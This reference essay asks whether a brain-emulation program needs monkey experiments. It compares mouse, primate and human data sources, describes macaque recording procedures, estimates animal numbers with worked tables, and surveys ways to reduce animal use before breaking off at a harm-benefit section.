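Published plans for emulation do not settle whether the program needs monkeys. Zanichelli and colleagues go straight from the mouse to the human, but they list marmosets and macaques among the species they were unable to cover, so the omission doesn't mean that they consider monkeys unnecessary. Elsewhere, planners have said at most that a cautious team might want to try its methods on monkeys before trying them on a person.

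### What monkeys have that mice lack

The case for monkeys comes mainly from people who work with them. In the 2025 Transmitter essay *Without monkeys, neuroscience has no future*, neuroscientists including Cory Miller and Doris Tsao argue that primate brains are organized differently from those of other animals, with much larger frontal and parietal lobes relative to the rest of the brain, special visual circuits for social information about other members of the species, and a more modular structure. They also credit decades of monkey research for the implants that now let paralyzed people control robotic limbs.

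A year later, The Transmitter's *The neuroscience questions that need nonhuman primates* (2026) asked 17 neuroscientists what might remain unanswered if support for monkey research kept falling. *Monkeys are essential in key areas of neuroscience*, a summary by the European Animal Research Association (EARA), which defends such research, groups the answers into five areas: vision, cognition, motor control, social behavior and emotion, and development and aging. All 17 had worked with monkeys, and the question invited them to list reasons for continuing, so the survey is poor evidence of what neuroscientists in general think. But much of what it reports is anatomy that anyone can check.

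The difference is easiest to see in vision. Mice have a panoramic view, but their eyesight is so poor that it would count as legal blindness in a person. Monkeys and humans have forward-facing eyes with a fovea, a small spot in the retina that sees fine detail. According to Marmolab, a vision laboratory at the University of Rochester, the fovea covers less than one degree of the visual field but takes up far more than its share of visual cortex. The eyes move two or three times a second to point the fovea at whatever matters. Reading depends on this system, and experiments on mice can't show whether a model of it works.

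The prefrontal cortex matters even more to this program, because people who want emulations for AI safety want to copy a particular person's judgment. Mount Sinai's *The Crucial Importance of Nonhuman Primates to Understand Human Brain Function* describes some prefrontal regions as existing in rodents only in "extremely rudimentary forms". Macaques have these regions and can learn tasks that require briefly holding information in mind.

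None of this proves that the program needs monkeys. The program will get the wiring of the human prefrontal cortex from a human brain. If neurons there follow the same rules as neurons elsewhere, rules learned in mice will be enough to turn that wiring into a working model. The program will need monkeys if neurons in the prefrontal cortex follow different rules.

### Whether rules learned in mice hold in primates

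Zanichelli and colleagues call the mouse the critical test of whether researchers can infer a brain's activity from its structure and molecules. But a method could pass that test and still fail in a primate.

Several findings suggest that the program might need monkeys. UChicago News describes a study that used electron microscopes to compare 107 neurons from the visual cortex of macaques with 81 from mice. The macaque neurons had two to five times fewer synapses. If a team modeled macaque neurons but gave each synapse the strength of a typical mouse synapse, the modeled neurons would probably receive too little input to behave normally.

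Even a difference in cell counts between species can mislead. *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (2022) found about 2.5 times as many interneurons in human samples as in mouse samples. Most interneurons inhibit other neurons, but the main excitatory cells in the human samples did not receive much more inhibition, because the probability of connections also differed.

The most worrying example is the effect of movement on the visual cortex. Activity there rises when a mouse moves, and for about a decade researchers treated this as a general feature of vision. The Transmitter reports that in marmosets and macaques, movement lowers activity or has no effect. A team could correct for the number of synapses by looking at human tissue, but it might never have noticed this difference without recording from a living primate.

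Mice and monkeys are also alike in some respects. Wildenberg, Li and colleagues, in *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, found that synapses form at similar rates and at similar ages in the macaque and the mouse. Researchers had expected slower development in primates, which live longer and mature later. Some rules therefore carry over from mice to monkeys and others don't, and so far researchers have found out which by checking them one at a time. Nobody has yet tested a general method of predicting activity from structure in a monkey, because no reliable method exists for any mammal.

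### Whether the jump in size matters

Human brains have more than a thousand times as many neurons as mouse brains. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a marmoset has about 640 million neurons and a rhesus macaque about 6.4 billion, so the two monkeys are convenient steps between mouse and human. The last column gives Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates of how much raw image data is needed to map each brain at a resolution of ten nanometers. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

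| Brain | Neurons | Raw images |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 exabyte |
| Marmoset | 640 million | 11.6 exabytes |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 208 exabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes |

Each step increases the number of neurons roughly tenfold, and an engineer would rather take three tenfold steps than one thousandfold step. But most of the engineering does not require a monkey. Donated human brains, or pig brains from a slaughterhouse, could show whether stains and gels penetrate large slabs of tissue evenly. Teams can test their computers on invented wiring, as the builders of earlier human-scale simulations did.

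Size may also change how a brain works. Signals take longer to cross a large brain, so a human model might need timing details that a mouse model can leave out. This is a better argument for monkeys than the volume of data, but it is more speculative.

### What human tissue and patients can supply

Human tissue is the best source of data on wiring and molecules, because the program ultimately aims to copy a human brain. The cubic millimeter of cortex that researchers mapped in 2024 came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. It yielded 1.4 petabytes of images, in which software found about 150 million synapses. Surgical tissue is fresh, but it comes from people with a brain disease and only from regions where surgeons have a reason to cut. Donated brains can provide every region, though their tissue deteriorates in the hours after death.

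Donated human brains are already good enough for molecular atlases. *迄今最详细基底神经节图谱发布，与多种疾病相关* (李, 2026) describes a study of nearly four million cells from two brain regions of 178 people. The proportions of different kinds of cells varied from person to person, especially among non-neuronal cells. An emulation of a particular person would have to reproduce that variation, and studying a few monkeys would reveal nothing about it.

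Slices of surgical tissue can also stay alive for a while in a dish. Researchers attach fine glass electrodes to single cells, inject current and measure how they fire, or stimulate one neuron and record the response in another. A program could test part of its method on human neurons by measuring the cells, mapping the same slice, and checking whether the map predicts the measurements. But a slice has lost its connections to the rest of the brain, so researchers cannot use it to learn what the neurons would do when the patient recognizes a face.

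Researchers need awake patients for that. One team used Neuropixels probes to record 596 neurons in eight people during brain surgery, up to about 100 at a time. Such recordings typically last 10 to 20 minutes, and the brain moves with every heartbeat and breath. Other teams have collected data on language, which monkeys can't provide, by recording hundreds of neurons while patients listened to speech or prepared to speak. They found cells that responded to particular sounds or word meanings.

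Implants last much longer. Utah arrays, grids of 96 stiff electrodes, have worked in people for years, though each usually picks up well under 150 separate neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025, its first three users had used it for more than 4,900 hours in daily life, far longer than any laboratory animal spends in a recording session. Both kinds of implant cover only a tiny part of the brain, and surgeons choose the location to help the patient.

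Researchers cannot yet use optogenetics in living people, for ethical reasons and because the genes and the light are hard to deliver. The alternatives, magnetic stimulation through the skull and deep brain stimulation, affect large groups of cells at once. Researchers also cannot record from a healthy person for weeks and then remove the brain for mapping. With consent, surgeons could record briefly from tissue they were about to remove anyway, and a laboratory could map it afterwards. This might produce a very small aligned human dataset, but matching each signal to a cell in the map would be difficult.

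Together, these sources considerably weaken the case for monkeys. But they don't include perturbation or long recordings from tissue that researchers later map, which would be the two best tests of a model.

### The argument that monkeys are poor models

Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, a German doctors' group that campaigns against animal experiments, published a detailed scientific case against monkey brain research in 2023. The group notes that the human cortex has ten times the surface area of a macaque's. The primary visual area takes up about 10% of a macaque's cortex and 3% of a human's, and the front of the human brain contains a region that macaques lack. In one comparison of how brain regions connect, 45% of the connections differed substantially between the species. Macaques are bad at remembering sounds, and a review of research on faces concluded that they probably do not recognize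 individuals the way people do. Many of these findings come from monkey researchers.

The group also argues that the experiments distort their own results, because thirst affects how cells function and long-term stress affects the whole brain. In studies, monkeys held in chairs soon stopped looking anxious, and their cortisol, a stress hormone, returned to normal. The researchers thought the hormone response had become blunted, and did not conclude that the monkeys had relaxed.

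EARA's *Brain research & monkeys* summarizes a reply by neuroscientists, including EARA's outgoing chair and its executive director. They write that monkeys give insight into human object recognition, attention and planning, and that rodents differ too much from humans to replace monkeys. They also expect newer tools, particularly viruses that carry genes into chosen brain pathways, to make monkey studies more informative.

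Both sides are mainly arguing about whether findings in macaques will help patients. An emulation program would ask whether its method for turning a map into a working model still succeeds on a different kind of brain, and the differences between species are useful for testing that. If a method developed in mice also predicts activity in macaques, whose brains differ from both mouse and human brains, it is more likely to work in humans. The critics are right, however, that a program should not fill gaps in a human model with macaque data, least of all in areas involved in hearing and language.

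The objection about stress is harder to answer, because a model fitted to recordings from thirsty, restrained monkeys may be accurate only for monkeys in that state. The same problem affects mice, and human patients have epilepsy or paralysis, so dropping monkeys would not remove it. Wireless recording from animals moving around their home cages would help, but it would record fewer neurons.

### What happens to a macaque in a recording project

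Ärzte gegen Tierversuche gives a hostile account of these projects, but the sequence of steps it describes is standard.

A young macaque arrives from a breeder, goes through quarantine and gets used to the laboratory. Staff then train it to climb into a primate chair, which keeps it seated, and to accept restraint. Next, it learns a task on a screen, such as looking at a dot and then at whichever picture it saw earlier. Training can take many months.

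Most laboratories motivate the monkey by controlling how much it drinks. It earns water or juice for correct answers and, according to the group, gets nothing else to drink during its working week. Protocols normally guarantee a daily minimum, so a monkey that earns less is given the difference afterwards. Researchers call this positive reinforcement. The group replies that willing monkeys would work for a treat without being made thirsty first.

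Once the monkey performs the task reliably, surgeons operate under general anesthesia. They screw a metal post to the skull so the head can be held still, then open the bone above the area of interest. They install either a chamber there, through which researchers can lower electrodes each day, or a permanent electrode array. After the monkey recovers, it does the task for hours a day, usually on weekdays, sitting in the chair with its head fixed while the electrodes record.

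This can go on for years. Researchers often use the same monkey for several questions, which may require new training and another operation to reach a different part of the brain. Between sessions the monkey may live with others, but repeatedly removing it can disturb its social position, and monkeys that stop getting along may end up living alone. Surgery can also go badly wrong. The group cites a 2009 pathology report that gave severe brain injury with shock as the cause of death of Jara, a monkey at a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, though a single report doesn't show how often this happens.

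At the end of an experiment, laboratories usually kill the monkey to examine slices of its brain and confirm where the electrodes were. Some monkeys retire to sanctuaries or group housing when nobody needs the brain. In an emulation program, any monkey chosen for brain mapping would have to die.

Most studies of this kind use two macaques, sometimes three. Researchers use the second to check that the first was not unusual. The neuroscientists Pascal Fries and Eric Maris point out that results from two animals support firm conclusions only about those two, and that conclusions about the species would take many more animals. They think larger studies, shared between laboratories, are worth considering for a few exceptionally important questions.

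### Monkey brain mapping in 2025 and 2026

China has the largest effort. On September 20, 2025, scientists launched the International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping, which will study marmoset, macaque and human brains. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* names Mu-ming Poo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as its chair. Poo and Qing-ming Luo started the project after early work on gene activity and connections across the whole macaque brain, according to the International Brain Initiative's *Brain Mapping Working Group*. GMT8 Press reports that the consortium has a ten-year plan, with a map of connections across a whole primate brain, sorted by cell type, as its first milestone. China has 23 government-backed monkey research facilities and the United States has seven national primate centers, according to the 2025 essay in The Transmitter.

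These maps are "mesoscale", meaning they show which cells in one region send fibers to which other regions, without resolving individual synapses. Xinhua's *Chinese-led international team releases landmark findings on mesoscale brain mapping research* describes ten studies from July 2025 that extended this work from rodents to primates. *Single-Neuron Projectomes in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex Reveal Primate-Specific Connectivity Principle*, a Chinese Academy of Sciences release from the same month, describes how researchers injected viruses at 19 sites in the prefrontal cortex of macaques and traced 2,231 neurons through the whole brain, or about one in three million of a macaque's neurons. The traced neurons reached similar kinds of target to their counterparts in mice, but had longer main fibers, fewer side branches and smaller endings.

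Chinese teams have also produced cell atlases. *人类为什么能思考“我是谁”？* (徐, 谢 and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the whole marmoset brain, which covers more than 490,000 cells and took over 100 people four years. It is part of a series of maps called Marmoset Brain Mapping, whose makers also published a method in November 2025 for tracing fiber bundles through the whole brain. *大脑并非“越老越差”，科学家在猴脑中找到“抗衰密码”* (刁, 2026) describes an atlas of aging that used 28 female macaques aged 5 to 31.

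Japan has concentrated on marmosets. Its national project Brain/MINDS began in 2014 and has built maps of the marmoset brain's structure, gene activity and connections. A successor that started in 2024 focuses more on computer models and human disease.

In the United States, the NIH has put $500 million into a network that makes cell atlases of mammalian brains. In November 2026 the network published an atlas of the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures involved in movement and decisions. Researchers used the brains of six humans, three macaques and two marmosets. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026) reports that they found 61 groups of cells shared by all three species, which supports applying results from monkeys to people. One of the project's scientists expects the next set of papers to cover the whole human brain.

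A program could use all of this and would have little reason to make its own monkey cell atlas. But none of these projects is mapping every synapse in a monkey's brain. Researchers have mapped only tiny macaque samples in that much detail, including one of about 0.004 cubic millimeters.

### Three options

The program could do without monkeys and spend the money on human tissue and patients. This would avoid years of training and the problem of finding a supply of monkeys, and work on human brains could start as soon as the mouse results looked good. It would also be much easier to defend in public. The risk is that if a human model failed, the team would find it very hard to tell whether its map was faulty, its simulation too crude or its mouse rules wrong for primates, because it would have no living primate in which to test these possibilities.

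A small validation study would test the last of these possibilities. Researchers would first fix their rules using mouse data. They would then record from a patch of a monkey's visual cortex and map the same cubic millimeter or so. A separate team, given only the map and the pictures the monkey had seen, would predict the activity before looking at the recordings. If its predictions were about as accurate as those for mice, the program could go on to humans with more confidence. If not, the program could look for the missing rule and check any correction in slices of human tissue.

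Watching pictures takes less training than a decision task and should not require making the monkeys thirsty. The study should also record while the monkeys move, because a method trained only on mice may wrongly predict that activity rises when they do. Four finished animals would be better than the usual two. If one animal in four succeeds, which is the better end of the MICrONS success rate, the study would need to start with 16, although practice on mice should reduce the losses. Marmosets are smaller than macaques and have a smooth cortex that is easier to image. One of the scientists behind the Chinese marmoset atlas also thinks their auditory cortex is closer to ours than a macaque's is, at least in its molecules. Macaques are the better test of brain size and of the prefrontal cortex.

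Some of this work might need no additional monkeys. Laboratories already record from macaques for years and then kill them to examine their brains. A program could offer to pay for preserving and mapping the recorded tissue, provided the laboratory could chemically fix it well enough. The datasets would be imperfect, with few recorded neurons and old electrode damage, but they would give an early warning if the rules derived from mice were badly wrong.

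A full monkey emulation would require mapping at least one entire brain, recording from and perturbing the brains of other monkeys, and testing whether the finished model behaved like the original. Max Schons expects each mouse connectome after the first to cost tens of millions of dollars. At the same price per cubic millimeter, a marmoset connectome would cost hundreds of millions and a macaque connectome several billion. Much of that money would go to microscopes and computers that the program would need for a human brain anyway, so emulating a macaque would be useful practice. It would also be the only way to find out, before trying a human, whether a copied primate keeps its memories and habits.

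That test is less valuable than it sounds, because a monkey copy could only perform tasks the monkey had learned, whereas a human copy could describe its memories and people who had known the original could check them. The remaining reason to practice on a monkey is that a badly made human copy might suffer, but a badly made monkey copy might suffer too.

The small study is the best default because it tests the assumption most likely to fail and uses far fewer monkeys than a full emulation. A program should drop the small study if human slices and patient recordings can test the mouse rules well enough. It should consider a full emulation only if the small study fails for reasons that nobody can explain from a cubic millimeter of cortex, for example because the activity depends on signals from distant parts of the brain.

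## Estimating the number of animals and reducing it

Since published plans give no totals, those below are this reference's own estimate, laid out so that anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and redo the sum. For each study:

animals = D × A ÷ S × (1 + B)

D is the number of usable datasets the program needs. A dataset might be one mapped brain, one survey of brain activity, or one experiment that switches a single type of neuron on or off. A is the number of animals whose data go into each finished dataset. S is the success rate, the share of all animals entering the study, including practice animals, whose data pass every check. B is the number of animals bred but never used for each animal that is used.

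For example, the MICrONS project recorded from and mapped the same piece of mouse cortex. It needed one dataset from one mouse and operated on 31 mice to get it, so D and A are both 1 and S is 1/31. If B is 1.4, the total is 31 × 2.4, or about 74 mice.

### Animals bred but not used

B is easy to overlook because most of these animals are never used in an experiment. Suppose a study needs mice with two added genes, one for a light-sensitive protein and one that limits the protein to a single type of neuron. If each parent carries one copy of a different one of these genes, only a quarter of the pups inherit both. If the researchers also want only males, they can use one pup in eight, so B is seven.

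Official figures give a lower average. Understanding Animal Research's *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* lists 734,967 experimental procedures on mice and 1,041,539 procedures for creating and breeding genetically altered mice, or about 1.4 for each experimental one. That ratio leaves out surplus mice that weren't genetically altered. Doctors Against Animal Experiments' *Over 3 million animals used in experiments* cites official German figures for 2024, when laboratories used 1,327,931 animals in experiments and another 1,109,100 were surplus. That makes B about 0.8 across all species. B was much higher in Brussels, at about 2.7. The Brussels Times' *Over 50,000 animals were tested on in the Brussels Capital Region* reports 133,693 unused animals there in 2022, nearly all of them mice, and just over 50,000 used.

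These countries count differently, so the estimate uses 0.8, 1.4 and 2.7 as its low, middle and high values. The surplus is still too large to ignore. The European Commission (2020) counted it for the first time and reported 12.6 million animals in the EU for 2017.

### The sum for mice

Each cell below shows D × A ÷ S.

| Study | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain maps | 4 × 1 ÷ 1/2 = 8 | 12 × 1 ÷ 1/4 = 48 | 40 × 1 ÷ 1/10 = 400 |
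| Aligned datasets | 10 × 1 ÷ 1/4 = 40 | 50 × 1 ÷ 1/10 = 500 | 279 × 1 ÷ 1/31 = 8,649 |
| Recording surveys | 1 × 139 ÷ 3/4 = 185 | 5 × 139 ÷ 1/2 = 1,390 | 20 × 139 ÷ 1/4 = 11,120 |
| Perturbation | 23 × 5 ÷ 3/4 = 153 | 200 × 10 ÷ 1/2 = 4,000 | 1,000 × 20 ÷ 1/4 = 80,000 |
| Learning | 1 × 40 ÷ 3/4 = 53 | 3 × 100 ÷ 1/2 = 600 | 10 × 400 ÷ 1/4 = 16,000 |
| **Mice used** | about 440 | about 6,500 | about 116,000 |
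| Bred but not used | about 350 | about 9,200 | about 314,000 |
| **Total** | **about 800** | **about 16,000** | **about 430,000** |

The low case for whole-brain maps is two males and two females of one age. The middle case is three of each sex at two ages, and the high case is ten. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, so the success rates in that row are guesses.

For aligned datasets, the best and worst success rates are 8 in 31 and 1 in 31. Both come from MICrONS, where researchers shortlisted eight of 31 mice and picked one. The high case assumes a separate dataset for each of the 279 brain areas in the International Brain Laboratory's survey. Many of those areas lie too deep for a microscope, so even 279 successful datasets would not all match the quality of MICrONS.

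The figure of 139 mice per recording survey also comes from that survey. Each survey covers one activity. The middle case assumes five surveys, covering a task, sleep, exploration, feeding and meeting other mice. The high case repeats all five for each sex and at two ages. Because the 139 mice exclude an unknown number of failures, S is again a guess.

The perturbation row is based on a study in which researchers silenced 23 types of neuron in fruit flies, using about 20 pairs of flies for each type. In the low case, researchers test 23 types in mice, with only five mice for each. In the high case, they use 20 animals per type and test 1,000 types, which is still only some of the types in a mouse brain.

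The numbers in the learning row are the least reliable. They are placeholders until the first mouse maps exist, and are included only so that the total covers learning.

The high case is more than 500 times the low one. To show which inputs cause the difference, the next table starts from the middle case and raises one input at a time to its high value.

| Input raised | Total mice |
|---|---|
| None (the middle case) | 16,000 |
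| Perturbation experiments, 200 to 1,000 | 54,000 |
| All success rates, to their worst values | 33,000 |
| Recording surveys, 5 to 20 | 26,000 |
| Mice per perturbation experiment, 10 to 20 | 25,000 |
| Unused mice per mouse used, 1.4 to 2.7 | 24,000 |
| Aligned datasets, 50 to 279 | 21,000 |
| Whole-brain maps, 12 to 40 | 16,000 |

The number of mice depends far more on the number of perturbation experiments than on anything else. Whole-brain maps are the most expensive item in the budget but hardly affect the total. A funder that wants to limit the number of mice should therefore ask how the program will choose its perturbation experiments before asking how many brains it will map.

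### The sum for monkeys

The number of monkeys depends on what the program decides to do, and it may need none. The low case is the small validation study, with four usable animals. In the middle case, the program extends that study to three parts of the cortex and adds ten ordinary recording or perturbation studies. In the high case, it attempts a full monkey emulation.

| Study | Low | Middle | High |
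|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned datasets | 4 × 1 ÷ 1/4 = 16 | 12 × 1 ÷ 1/4 = 48 | 40 × 1 ÷ 1/10 = 400 |
| Recording and perturbation | None | 10 × 2 ÷ 1/2 = 40 | 50 × 4 ÷ 1/2 = 400 |
| Whole-brain maps | None | None | 4 × 1 ÷ 1/4 = 16 |
| **Monkeys used** | **16** | **88** | **816** |

The middle case assumes the usual two monkeys per recording study, and the high case assumes four. The numbers of studies are guesses, as is the assumption that half the monkeys produce usable data. Using the same monkey in several studies would lower the total.

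B works differently for monkeys, because breeders seldom kill healthy young macaques for having the wrong genes. Someone still has to keep the parents, and the young until they are old enough to use. US laboratories held about 0.75 monkeys for breeding or in reserve for each monkey they used in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, the middle case would involve about 150 monkeys and the high case about 1,400. Most of the additional animals would not undergo experiments, so counting them as used would be misleading.

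The number of recording and perturbation studies affects the monkey total more than any other input. Raising it from 10 to 50 in the middle case increases the total from 88 to 248, even with two monkeys per study.

### How the totals compare with existing use

The latest official figures come from the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026), the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026), and APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2026), which covers the United States. The last two rows show this reference's estimates of the number of animals used, spread evenly over five years.

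| | Mice per year | Monkeys per year |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Norway, 2023 | 3,560,004 used for the first time | 4,392 used for the first time |
| Great Britain, 2025 | 734,967 experimental procedures | 1,845 used for the first time |
| United States, fiscal 2025 | No useful count | 60,920 used |
| Program, middle case | 1,300 | 18 |
| Program, high case | 23,000 | 160 |

Even in the high case, the program would add less than 1% to the number of mice used in the EU and Norway, and about 3% to the number of experimental procedures on mice in Britain. Neuroscience alone might be a fairer comparison. Basic research on the nervous system accounted for 632,968 uses of animals of all species in the EU and Norway in 2023, and the high case would add about 4% to that. The United States has no useful total because its Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice bred for research. Laboratories there reported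 using 2,940 mice in fiscal 2025, a tiny fraction of the real number.

The program might also use mice that do not appear in the European figures. Killing a mouse only to take its brain does not count as a procedure, although some countries publish separate totals for these killings. German laboratories killed 626,538 animals in 2024 for organs and similar purposes. A program that practiced staining on brains obtained this way could report few procedures while killing many mice, so it should publish the number of mice killed as well as the number of procedures.

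The totals for monkeys mostly reflect drug testing. In Britain, 88% of experimental procedures on monkeys in 2025 were for regulatory purposes, leaving about 270 for all kinds of research combined. In the EU and Norway, 3,826 of the 4,392 monkeys were cynomolgus macaques. *Nonhuman Primate Models in Biomedical Research* (National Academies, 2023) reports that in the United States, private industry probably uses most imported cynomolgus macaques, while researchers with public grants mainly use rhesus macaques. If Europe is similar, the numbers of rhesus macaques and marmosets are a better guide to the size of monkey neuroscience than the total. Laboratories in the EU and Norway used 165 rhesus macaques and 328 marmosets and tamarins for the first time in 2023.

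The high case would add about a third to those 493 animals each year, and the middle case less than 4%. The program's monkeys would therefore make up a large share of neuroscience use only if it attempted a full emulation or put all its work in one small country. Bijker, Geluk and colleagues (2025), in *Research Involving Non-Human Primates*, report that the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience keeps 16 to 20 rhesus macaques for its work on vision. Even the low case would use about that many.

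These comparisons count monkeys used for the first time, which understates how many are in laboratories at any moment because many stay in research for years. About 39% of the uses of rhesus macaques in the EU and Norway in 2023 were reuses of animals that had already been in a procedure. *We call for end to monkey tests at EU meeting*, by the campaign group Cruelty Free International, gives the only estimate for brain research in particular, "several hundred" monkeys a year across Europe. It cites no source, but the estimate is consistent with 493.

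Assuming an even spread over five years may also understate a crash program's peak annual demand for monkeys. If the program ordered all 88 monkeys of the middle case in its first year, and all were rhesus macaques, the order would equal more than half the number of rhesus macaques used for the first time in the EU each year.

### Settling the modeling questions in smaller animals

Working on worms, flies and fish first mainly reduces D. Nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs, and each candidate, such as the direct electrical links between some neurons, adds mouse experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy, which collects every kind of data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies. Researchers could then remove one detail at a time from a model and see whether its predictions get worse. If the predictions don't get worse,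 researchers have a reason to skip the mouse studies of that detail.

Small brains are especially good for this because perturbation can cover all or most of them. Researchers have proposed switching on the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and measuring how the others respond. The worm has about 300 neurons, so the job is large but finite. If such work showed that a quarter of the planned perturbation experiments in mice would be enough, the number in the middle case would fall from 200 to 50. That alone would spare 3,000 mice from experiments, or 7,200 mice in total counting those bred but not used.

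The saving is uncertain, partly because small animals present their own problems. Schons writes that the best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it crawls. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no current software can track its twisting body. Fly neurons are finer than mouse neurons and need sharper images. Each species often needs new methods, so researchers may learn from a success in flies which details to model, without the mouse experiments becoming any easier.

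Experiments on worms and flies also cannot show whether the rules hold in a mammal, because mouse neurons form circuits, such as those of the cortex, that these animals do not have. The program would still need enough mouse experiments to find out where the rules fail.

Moving work from mice to fish may not reduce the official number of animals. European and British law protect vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not flies or most other invertebrates. Fish larvae are protected once they can feed themselves. Belgium's zebrafish procedures rose by 61% in 2023, mainly because one user had to switch from eggs to larvae, according to the European Commission. Since the existing aligned zebrafish dataset took hundreds of attempts, a fish program could use more animals than the mouse work it replaced. It might still be worth doing if fish suffer less, but anyone who claims to have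 reduced animal use should state which animals they counted.

### Sharing data

Reusing existing data also reduces D. The program would not have to repeat the International Brain Laboratory's survey of mice doing a task, which would cut the middle case from five recording surveys to four and use about 280 fewer mice in experiments. The published cell atlases and the MICrONS dataset save more work, though the estimate already leaves out new atlases.

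The case for sharing data is stronger for monkeys because each dataset takes so long to collect. Scientific advisers to the European Commission called for systematic reviews of all research on monkeys and for public databases to prevent duplication, and thought this could significantly reduce the number of monkeys used. A laboratory that has recorded from a macaque for three years may need only a small part of the data to answer its own question. Another team could use the rest to test an emulation method without a new monkey.

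Old data cannot replace an aligned dataset if nobody preserved the brain in a form that can be mapped. Existing recordings also come from the tasks and brain areas that interested the original researchers, and a program will need data from other tasks and areas.

### Getting more from each animal

Better instruments reduce A. The newest Neuropixels probe records from four times as many sites at once as its predecessor. If a recording survey then needed a quarter as many mice, A would fall from 139 to about 35, and the recording row of the middle case would fall from 1,390 mice to 350. This is the best case, because two neighboring sites often pick up the same neuron, and a survey needs enough mice to show how individuals differ, whatever probe it uses.

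A program can also use the same mouse in two studies. For example, it could map the brains of some mice from its recording surveys, provided the electrodes had not damaged the region of interest. But each extra session or operation adds to the mouse's burden.

Under European law, a laboratory may reuse an animal in a new procedure only after considering what the animal has already been through, and it may not plan to reuse it in a severe procedure. In 2023, reuse made up 1.3% of all uses in the EU and Norway.

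Better breeding reduces B and has fewer drawbacks. In the example with two added genes, if each parent carries two copies of its gene, every pup inherits both genes. If the study uses both sexes, nearly all the pups can then enter it. This doesn't work for genes that harm an animal with two copies. Another option is to use a virus to carry the gene into ordinary mice, which avoids the breeding problem but requires an injection into the brain. Sites can also share one colony and freeze sperm from lines they are not using, instead of each keeping its own live mice.

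Using too few animals is wasteful, because if a study is too small to answer its question, the animals in it have suffered for nothing and somebody may have to repeat the work. During a shortage of monkeys, researchers surveyed by the National Academies had enrolled fewer monkeys than planned in 57% of their active projects.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model that predicts how a particular animal's neurons will respond. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes the best-known example for the mouse, a network whose core is shared between mice. Researchers trained the network on more than 900 minutes of neural activity, recorded while the mice watched film clips. Other parts of the network adjust for where the mouse is looking and whether it is running, and a final part converts the core's output into a prediction for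 each recorded neuron.

Adapting the network to a new mouse took far less data than training a new one from scratch. Although it was trained only on natural films, it also predicted responses to moving dots and patterns of noise. When the team then applied it to the MICrONS mouse, it also predicted some anatomical features, including the types of some neurons.

A twin like this reduces D in the recording row. Researchers can show it a million pictures in software, find the few hundred that would reveal the most about a neuron, and show only those to a living mouse. It is still unclear how many mice this would save, because the twin covers only vision and the program would have to survey the whole brain.

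A twin would save few animals in the perturbation row, which matters most. The units in its network do not correspond to neurons in the mouse, so researchers cannot switch one off to learn what happens when a real neuron falls silent. That requires a model with the animal's wiring, which the program is trying to build. A twin is a simulation, so its accuracy is not evidence that an emulation would work. As the program's wiring-based models improve, researchers could use them to choose perturbation experiments, and this would save the most animals.

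### Organoids

Brain organoids mainly raise S, because a team can use them to test its viruses, gels and tracing software before operating on any mice. In the middle case, raising the success rate for aligned datasets from one in ten to one in four would cut that row from 500 mice to 200. Organoids could not produce all of that improvement. They generally have no working blood vessels, so they cannot be used to test whether fixative pumped through the vessels will reach every part of a brain. They also cannot help a surgeon learn to keep a skull window clear. Dead mouse brains are better for some of this practice, and slices of human tissue are better for checking results on mature neurons.

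Bijker and colleagues argue more generally that organoids, computer models and similar methods cannot simply replace an animal experiment, because they never measure the same things. They advise starting from the research question and looking for a combination of methods that answers it. In an emulation program, questions about memory would still require animals.

The table below applies an illustrative change to each term of the middle case. It leaves out digital twins because nobody yet has a basis for estimating their effect.

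| Change to the middle case | Term | Total mice |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 16,000 |
| Small organisms cut perturbation experiments from 200 to 50 | D | 8,500 |
| Shared data replace one recording survey | D | 15,000 |
| Better probes cut mice per survey from 139 to 35 | A | 13,200 |
| Practice raises success to 1/2 for maps and 1/4 for aligned datasets | S | 14,900 |
| Better breeding cuts unused mice per mouse used from 1.4 to 0.8 | B | 11,800 |
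| All of these together | | 3,800 |

Together, the changes would cut the total by about three-quarters. More than half of the possible reduction in mice would come from settling questions in small organisms, which is also the change that would take longest.

### Why haste works against reduction

All of these reductions require waiting. A convincing fly or fish emulation might take three to eight years, and a program that starts its mouse perturbation experiments before one exists has to choose them without knowing which details matter. In the example above, it would run all 200 experiments instead of 50.

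Trying several methods at once has a similar effect. Suppose researchers don't know which of three recording methods will work best, so they run the five surveys of the middle case with each. They use 4,170 mice instead of 1,390, then base the model mostly on the data from one method. A slower program would compare the methods on a few dozen mice first.

Haste also increases B. Breeding a line of mice with several added genes takes many months, so a crash program has to start its colonies before its laboratories are ready. If a microscope arrives three months late, mice bred for a study of young adults will be too old to use, and the breeder kills them and breeds replacements.

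If there is an even chance that the mouse results will make the middle-case monkey work unnecessary, starting that work early would waste an average of 44 monkeys that waiting would spare. The program would have to weigh this against the danger that an AI pause might end during the delay.

Extra microscopes, computers and proofreaders can speed up the mapping of a brain that is already fixed, without using more animals. The program could spend heavily on these while releasing animals for use in batches, each depending on the results of the last. Bijker and colleagues argue that applying the three Rs to one project at a time does little to reduce animal use across a field, and recommend planning from the field's long-term questions instead. A crash program with central funding would be unusually well placed to do this, because it could set one limit on animals for all its sites.

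## Weighing the harm against the purpose

A harm-benefit analysis is an assessment of whether the expected benefit of a project justifies the harm to its animals. European law requires one, and committees in many other countries do something similar. They do this after considering the three Rs. Even if a committee agrees that a project needs animals and will use as few as possible, it still has to decide whether the result is worth what the animals go through.

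### Bateson's cube

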